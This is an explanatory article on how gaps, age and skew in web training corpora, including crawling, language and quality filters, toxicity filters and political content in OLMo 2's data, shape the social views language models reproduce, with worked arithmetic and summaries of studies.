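# How Gaps, Age and Skew in Training Data Shape the Social Views Language Models Reproduce

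## How training text shapes the views a model expresses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text that typically includes much of the public web, along with books, code and reference works. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about immigration, religion and abortion as well as everyday matters. The answers contain social views, some stated outright and some assumed.

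The views a model expresses come partly from its training corpus, which covers some groups, languages, viewpoints and years far better than others. A coverage gap exists where a group or period has much less text than its share of the world would suggest. The model's views also come partly from later training, in which developers teach it how an assistant should behave. Users see only the answer, so they can easily mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

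### Predicting text, then training an assistant

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the text in the corpus. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe this as estimating a distribution. An ideal model would produce each continuation as often as the source of its training text does. If 54% of passages with a certain opening go on to support a policy, 54% of the model's continuations of that opening would support it too. A model at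 this stage is called a base model. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or chat model. Developers usually begin with example conversations selected for being helpful, so the responses need not resemble the corpus. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a scoring model to those judgements, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Wagner and Abend point out that each score rates a single answer, not a spread of answers. Training on the score alone would favour giving the top-scoring answer every time, but developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

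### Counting texts instead of people

Pretraining uses the piece of text as its unit and makes no reference to a population, so someone who posts forty times a day counts for far more than someone who never posts.

Training text can misrepresent how common a view is when some groups write more than others. Suppose group A makes up 20% of a population but writes 60% of the text. Seventy per cent of group A hold a certain view, compared with 30% of everyone else, and each group's writing reflects its members' opinions in the same proportions. Then 38% of the population holds the view, but 54% of the text expresses it.

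Share of people: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.38

Share of text: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54

A perfectly trained base model would express the view 54% of the time. A minority opinion would become a majority one in the model's output, even though nobody had lied and the training had not gone wrong. Using a larger model, or training longer on the same text, would only bring the answer closer to 54%. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) similarly points out that a model trained on Wikipedia, which has more articles about men than about women, is a model of Wikipedia rather than of the world.

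The example also understates the skew, because it assumes that supporters and opponents within a group write equally often. People tend to write down what seems worth saying. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. If, in both groups, a supporter writes twice as much as an opponent, and A still supplies 60% of the text, the view's share of the text rises from 54% to 68%.

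There is some direct evidence that models follow their training text, as the arithmetic would lead one to expect. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases for which a survey had already asked Americans whether they supported the ruling. They put the same questions to eight chat models. They also retrieved documents about each case from five open corpora and had a language model score how far each document supported the Court. Across the cases, the answers of two versions of OLMo, whose corpus is public, correlated with that corpus's scores at 0.63 and 0.57. Six of the eight models showed no significant correlation with surveyed opinion. The sample of cases is small, and OLMo was the only model for which the measured corpus matched the one its developers used. A correlation also doesn't show that the levels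 match, since a model could follow the corpus from case to case and still show support ten points too high throughout.

### How the prompt moves the answer

The 54% figure applies when the prompt gives no hint about who is writing, but most text contains many hints. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Training for prediction should therefore reward a model for picking up these hints.

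Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this down as a mixture over unseen speakers. Each possible speaker contributes what he or she would write, weighted by how well that speaker fits the context. With only two groups the formula is short:

P(view | prompt) = P(A | prompt) × 0.70 + P(not A | prompt) × 0.30

With no cue, the weight on A is its share of the text, 60%. Suppose the prompt contains a phrase three times as common in A's writing as in everyone else's. By Bayes' rule, the weight on A rises to 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.4), or 82%, and the answer rises to 63%. A phrase three times as common outside A lowers the weight to 33% and the answer to 43%. For the answer to match the population's 38%, the phrase would have to be six times as common outside A as within it. The wording of a question can therefore shift the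 answer even when the prompt doesn't name a group.

Kang and colleagues state that such a mixture approximates real people only if the corpus is representative, which it is not in the example. They also argue that post-training removes much of the flexibility. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a compatible account in *The Persona Selection Model*: pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete that account is. Kang and colleagues' comparison of seven pairs of base and chat models on human conversations provides some support. The base models gave human turns about the same probability as their own output, whereas the chat models gave their own output very high probability and human turns much less.

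Asking for a single answer adds another distortion. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. If heads comes up more than half the time, anyone scored on accuracy should call heads on every toss. A chat model that treated the made-up question this way would turn 54% into 100%, expressing in every reply a view that 62% of the population do not hold. Real chat models often hedge or lay out several positions, so this is the extreme case, but it shows how a modest skew in the text can grow in a model's replies.

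### Four sources of bias

A skewed answer can have several origins, and they call for different repairs.

Many people's views are missing from training data because they never write them online or share them only in private. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and that 2 billion remain offline. Access rises with income. 王 (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites ITU's figures that 93% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32% in low-income ones. Many people who are online read without posting, and much of what others post is in private groups. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) compares the problem to a poor sampling frame, the list from which a pollster draws respondents. Views common among English-speaking,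 educated and affluent people dominate, and models simulate rural people and minority-language communities less accurately. Pollsters can give extra weight to a group with few respondents, but weighting can't recover the views of people who are missing altogether.

Developers also discard some of the text they collect. They commonly run web pages through quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that keep or drop a page according to some standard of good text. That standard may suit some writers better than others.

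A corpus also combines writing from many years, so an opinion that many people have since abandoned can remain as common in it as it once was. A model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge matches best, may also be earlier than the date its developer reports. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) encountered this problem when comparing models trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025 with survey answers from 2019. The paper says it is unclear whether such models simulate the opinions of one era or a blend of several.

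Finally, post-training can add preferences that don't come from gaps in the corpus, because developers write the guidelines and raters choose between answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) warns that training towards a single "average" user risks flattening the range of views people hold. The evidence on how much post-training changes a model's politics is less clear. Drawing on earlier research, Xu and colleagues treat the shift as fairly small, and they found no significant link between their models' leanings and the post-training data. Kang and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues report large changes, but mostly in the spread of answers. Both could be right, because a model might keep roughly the same political lean while its answers lose most of their variety.

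*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests that pretraining a model on more writing from a population should improve how well it represents that population. The added text would do little about a preference that raters introduced after pretraining.

### Default views, attributed views and reading errors

Discussions of bias often conflate three outcomes that need separate tests. The default view is the one a model expresses when a question mentions no group. The attributed view is the one it gives when asked what a group thinks, or when asked to answer as a member. Reading errors are mistakes the model makes in interpreting texts by the group's members.

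Naming a group in a prompt may not lead a model to draw on the group's own writing. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain why in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. Authors seldom state their identity, and a passage that names a group is at least as likely to come from an outsider as from a member. If outsiders write half of all passages about what group A thinks, and portray 90% of A as holding the view, the model would attribute the view to 80% of A rather than 70%, even though A writes more than anyone else.

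Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four models from 2023, with 3,200 human participants and 16 identities. They asked whether a model's answers in the role of a group member were closer to members' own answers or to those of outsiders imitating them. When models played a person with impaired vision and were asked about life as a member of that group, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. Asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues had similarly found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that steering a model towards a US demographic group did not remove the mismatch with that group's polled opinions.

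The form of the request also affects how a model represents a group's views. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of base and chat models on 59 survey questions about economics. When the models answered as members of six groups, the base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, and the chat models roughly doubled them. In the made-up population, the 40-point gap between A and everyone else would become about 28 points with the base models and about 80 with the chat models. However, the chat models generally did better than the base models when asked to estimate the percentages directly. A chat model can evidently estimate a group's opinions fairly well and still exaggerate them when answering as a member of that group.

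A model can also distort measured opinion by misreading text. Suppose a researcher has a model sort posts by stance, with one post per person, and true support is 70% in group A and 30% elsewhere. If the model recognises 90% of the supportive posts from A but only 60% of those from everyone else, and never labels other posts as supportive, measured support is 63% in A and 18% elsewhere. The gap grows from 40 points to 45 although the model has expressed no opinion. Problems with the views a model attributes to people do not automatically carry over to labelling. When Wang and colleagues had the same kinds of persona judge whether phrases were toxic, the personas no longer resembled outsiders, because they barely changed the labels.

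### Whose views should a model match?

Calling 54% too high assumes that 38% is the right answer. Every comparison between models and people requires choosing a target like this before measuring. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a reference population does. They ask which population that should be for a general system like ChatGPT, but leave the question open.

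A country's adults are the convenient standard because pollsters already survey them, but they are an odd one for a product used around the world. The world's adults include billions who may never use the system. Its users are the people it serves, but using them as the standard leaves out anyone whom cost, language or the product itself has kept away. If A made up half the users in the example, the right figure would be 50%, and the same model would be off by 4 points instead of 16.

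The case for matching a model to experts is strong when a question has a factual answer. Wagner and Abend give the example of the Earth's shape. Based on a 2022 survey, a model that matched American adults would say the Earth is flat about one time in ten. Expertise settles only part of the dispute over whether a state may forbid in-person worship during a pandemic. Xu and colleagues included a Supreme Court case on that question, and 53.6% of respondents sided with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. A model that split its answers evenly would be close to the overall figure but more than 20 points away from either party.

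*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a more extreme example, with two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of something and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two percentages gets the total exactly right and each group wrong by 60 points. The same can happen in the made-up population, where a model that put support at 30% in group A and 40% among everyone else would still get the correct total of 38%.

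## Whose web pages survive the data filters

A jewellery designer in Taipei might have a website written mostly in English, with some of the text repeated in Chinese and a page of opinions about city politics. Before a language model can learn from the site, a crawler has to find it. Other programs then identify its language, score its quality, look for offensive words and compare it with pages already in the corpus. Developers order these steps differently, and most text is dropped at one of them.

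Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text remained after filtering a sample of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which many training corpora start. An English-language filter alone left 28.2% of the text. The rules behind RefinedWeb, an open corpus from 2023, left 13%. The stricter recipe for DCLM-Baseline, another open corpus, left 2.1%.

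### How a page gets into Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and gives the data away. According to a Mozilla Foundation count that it cites, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) puts that month's crawl at 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites).

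No crawler can fetch everything, so Common Crawl's software prioritises addresses close to the core of the web's network of links. Few sites link to a jeweller in Taipei, so the jeweller's pages get low priority.

The August 2026 crawl includes many small sites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sorted its domains by how well connected they were, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The least connected 99% of domains, among them a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, supplied 70.5% of the pages. The most connected 0.001%, which include WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times, supplied 2.7%. These top domains supplied thousands of times as many pages each, although big sites also have more pages.

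Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The figure was 27.5% in the least connected tier and 11.6% in the most connected one. Much of what individuals and small firms write is in the least connected tier, so a growing share of the text that appears to be theirs in a new corpus comes from older models.

### Publishers who block crawlers

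Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should not visit, and Common Crawl's crawler obeys it. Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files it collects with each crawl, so researchers can count how many outlets of each type refuse crawling.

A newspaper that depends on subscriptions, or hopes to sell its archive to AI developers, has good reason to block AI crawlers. A campaign group or a company blog wants as many readers as possible and gains little by blocking crawlers. If outlets act on these incentives, a training corpus loses edited reporting and keeps promotional writing.

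Blocking also makes a corpus older. Common Crawl does not alter its archive files after writing them, so if a newspaper began refusing the crawler in 2024, its articles from 2015 would still be in the archive. A model could then learn the newspaper's old positions on a social question but not its later ones, unless other sites had copied them.

The best measurement of the effect so far is in a paper from the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, cited by Common Crawl, which found that models lost almost none of their general knowledge when developers respected websites' refusals to be crawled. This is plausible because many sites repeat the same facts. Opinions and local reporting have fewer substitutes, and a test of general knowledge would not show that they were missing.

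### Language shares and language filters

English dominates the archive before any filter runs. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compared each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers:

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
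| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

English therefore has more than twice as many pages as its number of speakers would suggest, and Arabic has about a sixth as many. In the August 2026 figures from Visokay and colleagues, which count mixed-language pages separately, 35.9% of pages were in English only, 25.0% combined English with another language, and 37.3% contained no English. Counts that give each page a single language must classify the mixed pages as either English or the other language, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of figures.

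The crawl may cause some of the imbalance. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, which the online language observatory OBDILCI updated in April 2026, puts English at about 20% of all web pages and Chinese at 19%. If these figures are right, English's share of Common Crawl is twice its share of the web, while Chinese's is less than a third of its share of the web. The shortage of Chinese text would then have little to do with how much Chinese speakers write online. Both sets of numbers are estimates, though, and nobody has a complete list of web pages to check them against.

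To build an English corpus, a developer next runs a language-identification program, which scores how likely each page is to be in English, and keeps the pages that score above a threshold. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the settings that several corpora used. C4, which Google built in 2019, required a score of 0.99 from one such program, while RefinedWeb required 0.65 from another.

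Programs that identify a text's language make odd mistakes. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set covering 109 languages, includes an English citation of an article about the names of Nigerian states. An existing program labelled the citation as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, perhaps because of the Nigerian names. A French blog greeting in alternating capitals was classified as no language.

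Mistakes like these affect some regions more than others. When Lucy and colleagues removed the pages that one program scored lowest for English, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the lost text was ordinary English with unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Other pages mixed languages, as the Taipei designer's does, and the software scored each page as a whole. Asian pages still got lower English scores after the researchers allowed for topic and length. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth. The study probably understates the losses, because it began with pages that had already scored above 0.5 for English.

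### What counts as good writing

Some developers filter web pages for quality with rules. The rules for Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind, drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and pages that lack common English words such as "the" and "with". Other developers train a classifier to tell a reference collection from random web pages, then keep the pages that resemble the reference collection.

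Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, note that many filters use Wikipedia, books and newswire as the standard for quality. They ran a replica of GPT-3's quality classifier on high-school newspapers. The classifier was more likely to rate text as high quality if the school was in a wealthier, better educated or more urban area.

Lucy and colleagues studied this question using 10.3 million websites. Web authors rarely say who they are, but many sites have an "about" page that describes them. The researchers collected these descriptions from 24 Common Crawl snapshots between 2020 and 2023 and paired each with one random page from the same site. They used the description to identify the writer and ran the random page through ten quality and language filters.

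To extract social roles, the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a small language model to find the words people use for themselves, such as "designer" or "mother". The model found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' pages. For location, a program matched place names against a geographical index and used the surrounding words to choose between places with the same name, such as Alexandria in Egypt and Alexandria in Virginia. The researchers assigned each site to the country its "about" page mentioned most. In a hand-checked sample, these country labels were right for 91% of sites. They left out race and gender, which people state less often.

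Under the Gopher rules, the removal rate ranged from 19% for sites about law to 47% for sites about women's fashion. The rules removed 16% of pages from counsellors and people who called themselves atheists, and 42% from jewellery designers. Rates varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia.

Fashion lost 47%, but much of the lost text may have contained few views. When the researchers read samples from heavily filtered topics, they found product names and specifications on pages that had probably relied on pictures. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they have editors and budgets.

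The classifiers produced a different ranking, with more bearing on opinions. Blogs lost only 19% of their pages under the Gopher rules, but a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites placed 21% of blog pages in its lowest-scoring tenth, about twice the average. The pattern was reversed for news sites. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, 28% of news and media pages survived under the Wikipedia-based classifier, and 32% under one trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on every model-based quality filter.

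When filters keep news and drop blogs, the corpus has less writing by ordinary people and more writing about them. This matters because Wang and colleagues found that some model personas resemble outsiders' imitations. The next section covers the surviving sites' political leanings.

### Toxicity filters and the people they remove

Developers also remove text they consider harmful, using lists of banned words or classifiers that score a passage for toxicity. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight types of these filters. It also found that developers disclose less about them than they used to. The reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention any such filter, and Gemma's described its filtering only briefly and in general terms. Outsiders can therefore test only the published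 filters, which may differ from the private ones.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven data filters. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 crawl, found the people named in them, and looked those people up in a database of 10.8 million people built from Wikidata, the structured-data companion to Wikipedia. They grouped the names by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin, counting minorities such as African Americans as post-colonial. The table gives the average number of mentions per sample and the percentage each filter removed.

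| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
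| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's word list removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, and two of the toxicity classifiers removed them at least three times as often. Perspective removed mentions of both groups at similar rates. Much of the difference probably comes from pornography. The most frequent matches from C4's list were sexual words, and "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. HateBase, a list of terms from hate speech, produced stranger matches, including "slave" and "married to".

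The quality classifiers removed men more often than women. Western men were removed most often when the classifiers used Reddit links as their reference, and post-colonial men when they used Wikipedia. The classifiers also did little to remove toxic text. The Wikipedia version kept over 90% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

The imbalance before filtering is larger than any change the filters make. Western men made up about two thirds of the mentions before filtering, and women about 21%. Based on the table's percentages, C4's word list would lower the women's share by about 0.3 percentage points and the Reddit-based quality filter would raise it by about 3, leaving women at a quarter of the mentions or less in both cases. Some of the imbalance comes from the method, since Wikidata contains more men than women and more Westerners than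 others. The method also counts the people a text mentions, who may have had no part in writing it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentences that contained a word on C4's list, whereas C4's builders dropped the whole page. In this respect, the test makes the list's effect look milder than it was in practice.

### African American Language and its caricatures

The best-known harm of C4's word list is that it removed a disproportionate share of pages in African American English and of pages about LGBTQ+ identities. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. It has its own grammar. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually.

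Researchers ran a classifier over 12 open corpora, sampling the four largest. One of the corpora, C4, exists in versions with and without a word-list filter. The filter cut C4 from about 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of under 8%, but documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

Even without the list, such documents were scarce. Deas and colleagues report shares between 0.007% and 0.18% across the corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages they included as a baseline. They call this underrepresentation relative to US demographics. That is surely right, but population share overstates how much African American Language to expect in web text, because many of its speakers write their web pages in mainstream English. Their views can enter a corpus that way.

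The classifier was also inaccurate. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier must miss some genuine texts too, so the true share could be higher or lower than the published figures.

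Much of the remaining text poorly reflected how people talk. The annotators judged that 51% of the texts with genuine features in the filtered version of C4 were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others came from company accounts using borrowed slang to sell things. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out of filtered C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but their agreement on that question was no better than chance, so the figure is weak evidence.

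Adding more text from sources such as lyrics and advertisements would increase the amount of African American Language in the training data, but it might worsen how a model portrays the dialect's speakers. The model could learn to equate the dialect with the language of lyrics and advertisements, and reproduce that language when someone asks it to speak as a Black American. The later section on checking models covers whether they misread the dialect when they label texts.

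Deas and colleagues then compared 16 automated filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to keep mainstream English. Most of the 16 favored transcripts of real conversations over lyrics or tweets. Transcripts rarely appear online, however, so the researchers suspect the choice of sources matters more than the choice of filter.

### From lost pages to changed views

Most pipelines also remove duplicates. If two hundred sites reprint one news agency report, the corpus may keep a single copy. That stops one author from being counted two hundred times and brings the corpus a little closer to counting each person once. But removing duplicates can also undercount people. If thousands of campaigners each post the same letter under their own name, the corpus may keep only one copy.

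None of these studies shows how much any filter changes a trained model's views, because Lucy and colleagues, Stranisci and Hardmeier, and Deas and colleagues all examined text without training a model on it. The direct test would be to train one model on a filtered crawl and another on the same crawl unfiltered, then ask both the same opinion questions.

Arithmetic at least suggests how large the effect could be. In the made-up population from the opening section, group A wrote 60% of the text, and 70% of A's text expressed a certain view, compared with 30% of everyone else's. After filtering, A's share of the text is

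0.60 × (A's survival rate) ÷ [0.60 × (A's survival rate) + 0.40 × (others' survival rate)]

Suppose A's pages survive the Gopher rules at Northern Europe's rate of 74%, and everyone else's at Eastern Asia's rate of 69%. A's share rises to 61.7%, and the view's share of the text rises from 54% to 54.7%. If the survival rates are instead 81% and 53%, as they were for law and women's fashion, the view's share reaches 57.9%. A strict filter can raise it further. If A's pages survive at 32%, the rate for news sites under the Reddit-based classifier, and everyone else's at the classifier's overall rate of 10%, the view's share reaches 63%.

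A stricter filter can therefore skew the text more, and a corpus like DCLM-Baseline, which keeps about a fiftieth of the text, could be heavily skewed. If the filter favoured everyone else's pages over A's, the same sums would show the text moving towards the population's 38%. The sums also depend on the filter treating supporters and opponents within a group alike, which a toxicity filter may not do if one side of a dispute swears more.

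### The case for filtering and a challenge to it

Developers filter web text because filtering improves their models. When the training budget is fixed, every page of spam takes the place of something more useful. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens of web text. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight standard tasks than models trained on a random selection of the same size.

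Mohri and colleagues tested whether the advantage of filtering lasts when computing power is plentiful. They took 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each until further training stopped helping. The smallest models generally did better on filtered text. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. Larger models could also benefit from extra documents with their words shuffled, presumably because words on the same subject still appeared together.

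From experiments with up to 10 billion tokens, they project that training on the unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on text selected by RefinedWeb's filters at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest training runs. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the projection extrapolates across a 24,000-fold increase in text. Until then, filtering will probably continue to give better results.

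If the projection holds, it weakens the argument that filtering out unfashionable kinds of writing improves performance. Developers would still have reasons to remove abuse. The experiments also measured how well models predicted three collections of English text, two filtered from the web and one written by AI. Predicting those texts better doesn't establish that a model represents the excluded writers any better.

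Mohri and colleagues expect bad data to do harm mainly when it is factually wrong, as when enough pages name Copenhagen as the capital of France. For questions from four exam subjects, they found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. Disputes over immigration or religion have no agreed correct answer, and a model learns the proportion of writers on each side. In the made-up example, the view would still make up 54% of the text if every filter were removed, although 38% of the population holds it.

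## Political writing in open corpora and the models trained on them

Counting how many texts in a corpus take each side of a political dispute requires access to the corpus, which for most models only the developer has. The OLMo family is an exception because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it uses at every stage of training. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) sampled OLMo 2's training data, labelled the sampled texts by political leaning and compared the results with the models' answers.

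### Sampling and labelling a corpus

OLMo 2's pretraining uses 90% of its computing on Dolma, 22.4 terabytes of mostly web text, and the other 10% on Dolmino, a smaller and more strictly filtered collection. Post-training then uses a set of example conversations and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is preferred.

No academic group could run a large model over all of Dolma, so the researchers drew a random sample using reservoir sampling. A program reads through the corpus once and keeps the first N documents. It then admits each later document, the kth, with probability N/k and removes a random one to make room. Every document therefore has the same chance of ending up in the sample. The researchers left out source code and text in other languages.

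A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covered recipes and chemistry papers as well as political writing with no evident lean.

| Dataset | Documents | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Example conversations | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
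| Preference pairs | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

About 94% of Dolma is neutral by this count, and left-leaning documents make up 73% of the rest, or 4.2% of the total. With a sample this large, chance could change that 4.2% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Any serious error has to come from the labels or from counting documents rather than words, since a model learns from words but this method counts a long essay and a short comment equally.

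Left- and right-leaning documents also come from a different mix of sources. Among the 25 largest sources in Dolma, blogs supplied 17% of the right-leaning documents and 12% of the left-leaning ones, while well-known news outlets supplied 7% of the right-leaning documents and 11% of the left-leaning ones. The Guardian and HuffPost were the main left-leaning news sources. National Review, The Telegraph and The Spectator appeared on the right, but were less prominent than online communities and sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall.

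The contrast is much sharper in Dolmino, where news outlets supplied 14% of left-leaning documents and only 1% of right-leaning ones. The right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. This fits the tendency of quality classifiers to keep news and drop blogs, although Dolmino also has hand-picked sources that Dolma lacks. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is nearly the same in both corpora, but a model would learn from a different kind of conservative writing in each. A model whose conservative training text came mainly from creationist websites might describe conservatism poorly even if the corpus had as many right-leaning documents as left-leaning ones.

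### From documents to a stance score

A left or right label says little about what a text supports, so Ceron and colleagues had a model label the political documents again, this time for support or opposition on eight policies. They turned the counts into a score:

S = (A − D) / (A + D)

The score is S = (A − D) / (A + D), where A is the number of documents in favour of a policy and D is the number against. It is +1 if all are in favour, 0 if they split evenly and −1 if all are against. Neutral documents are not counted. The Dolma sample had 1,513 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 376 against, so S = 1,137 / 1,889 = 0.60. Ten supportive documents with no opposing ones would score +1, and so would ten thousand, so S measures which way a corpus leans, but not how much political writing it contains.

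The scores below were calculated from the published counts for Dolma and the preference pairs. "Liberal society" stands for civil rights, gender equality and minority protections, "liberal economic policy" for free markets and deregulation, and "restrictive financial policy" for spending cuts and debt reduction.

| Policy | Dolma, for | Dolma, against | Dolma, S | Preference pairs, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
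| Expanded environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Expanded welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | −0.36 |
| Liberal economic policy | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | −0.78 |

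The researchers scored the models on the same scale, using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. These websites match voters with parties by asking which statements the voters agree with. Because a change of wording can flip an answer, the researchers gave each model 72 versions of every statement and collected 30 answers to each version. That makes 2,160 answers per statement and more than half a million per model. For the models, A is the number of answers that agree with a statement and D is the number that disagree. A model that agreed 1,296 times and disagreed 864 times would score (1,296 − 864) / 2,160, or 0.20.

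OLMo 2's answers favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. They opposed free-market economics, spending cuts and limits on migration, and were close to neutral on law and order. Most tests of commercial chatbots find a political slant in the same direction. The lean was the same in the base model and after each stage of post-training, and it was similar in the smaller and larger versions of OLMo 2. The base model's stances were slightly weaker, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its less consistent answers.

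Corpus scores and model scores had an average correlation of 0.87, where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. An earlier version of the study, limited to OLMo 2's own data, reported 0.88 between Dolma and the base model, and 0.93 between the preference pairs and the model trained on them. Because the correlation was already strong for the base model and rose only slightly afterwards, the researchers concluded that the political lean probably enters during pretraining.

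### How much a correlation over eight policies can show

Each correlation is calculated from eight pairs of numbers. If the policies were a random sample of all the policies one could ask about, a correlation of 0.87 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.43 to 0.98. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true value could be much lower.

The choice of policies is a bigger problem than their number. The left usually supports four of them and opposes the other four, though Ceron and colleagues note that either side can favor spending restraint. A hypothetical model that learned nothing specific from Dolma and took the left-wing side of every question with equal force might score +0.5 on the first four policies in the table and −0.5 on the last four. Its correlation with Dolma would be 0.93, higher than the average for the real models.

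So a high correlation shows that the corpus and the model both lean left, but it is little evidence that the model has learned the finer pattern, such as the text in Dolma being much more hostile to spending cuts than to restrictions on migration. Testing that would require many more policies, preferably including some on which the corpus departs from the usual left-wing position.

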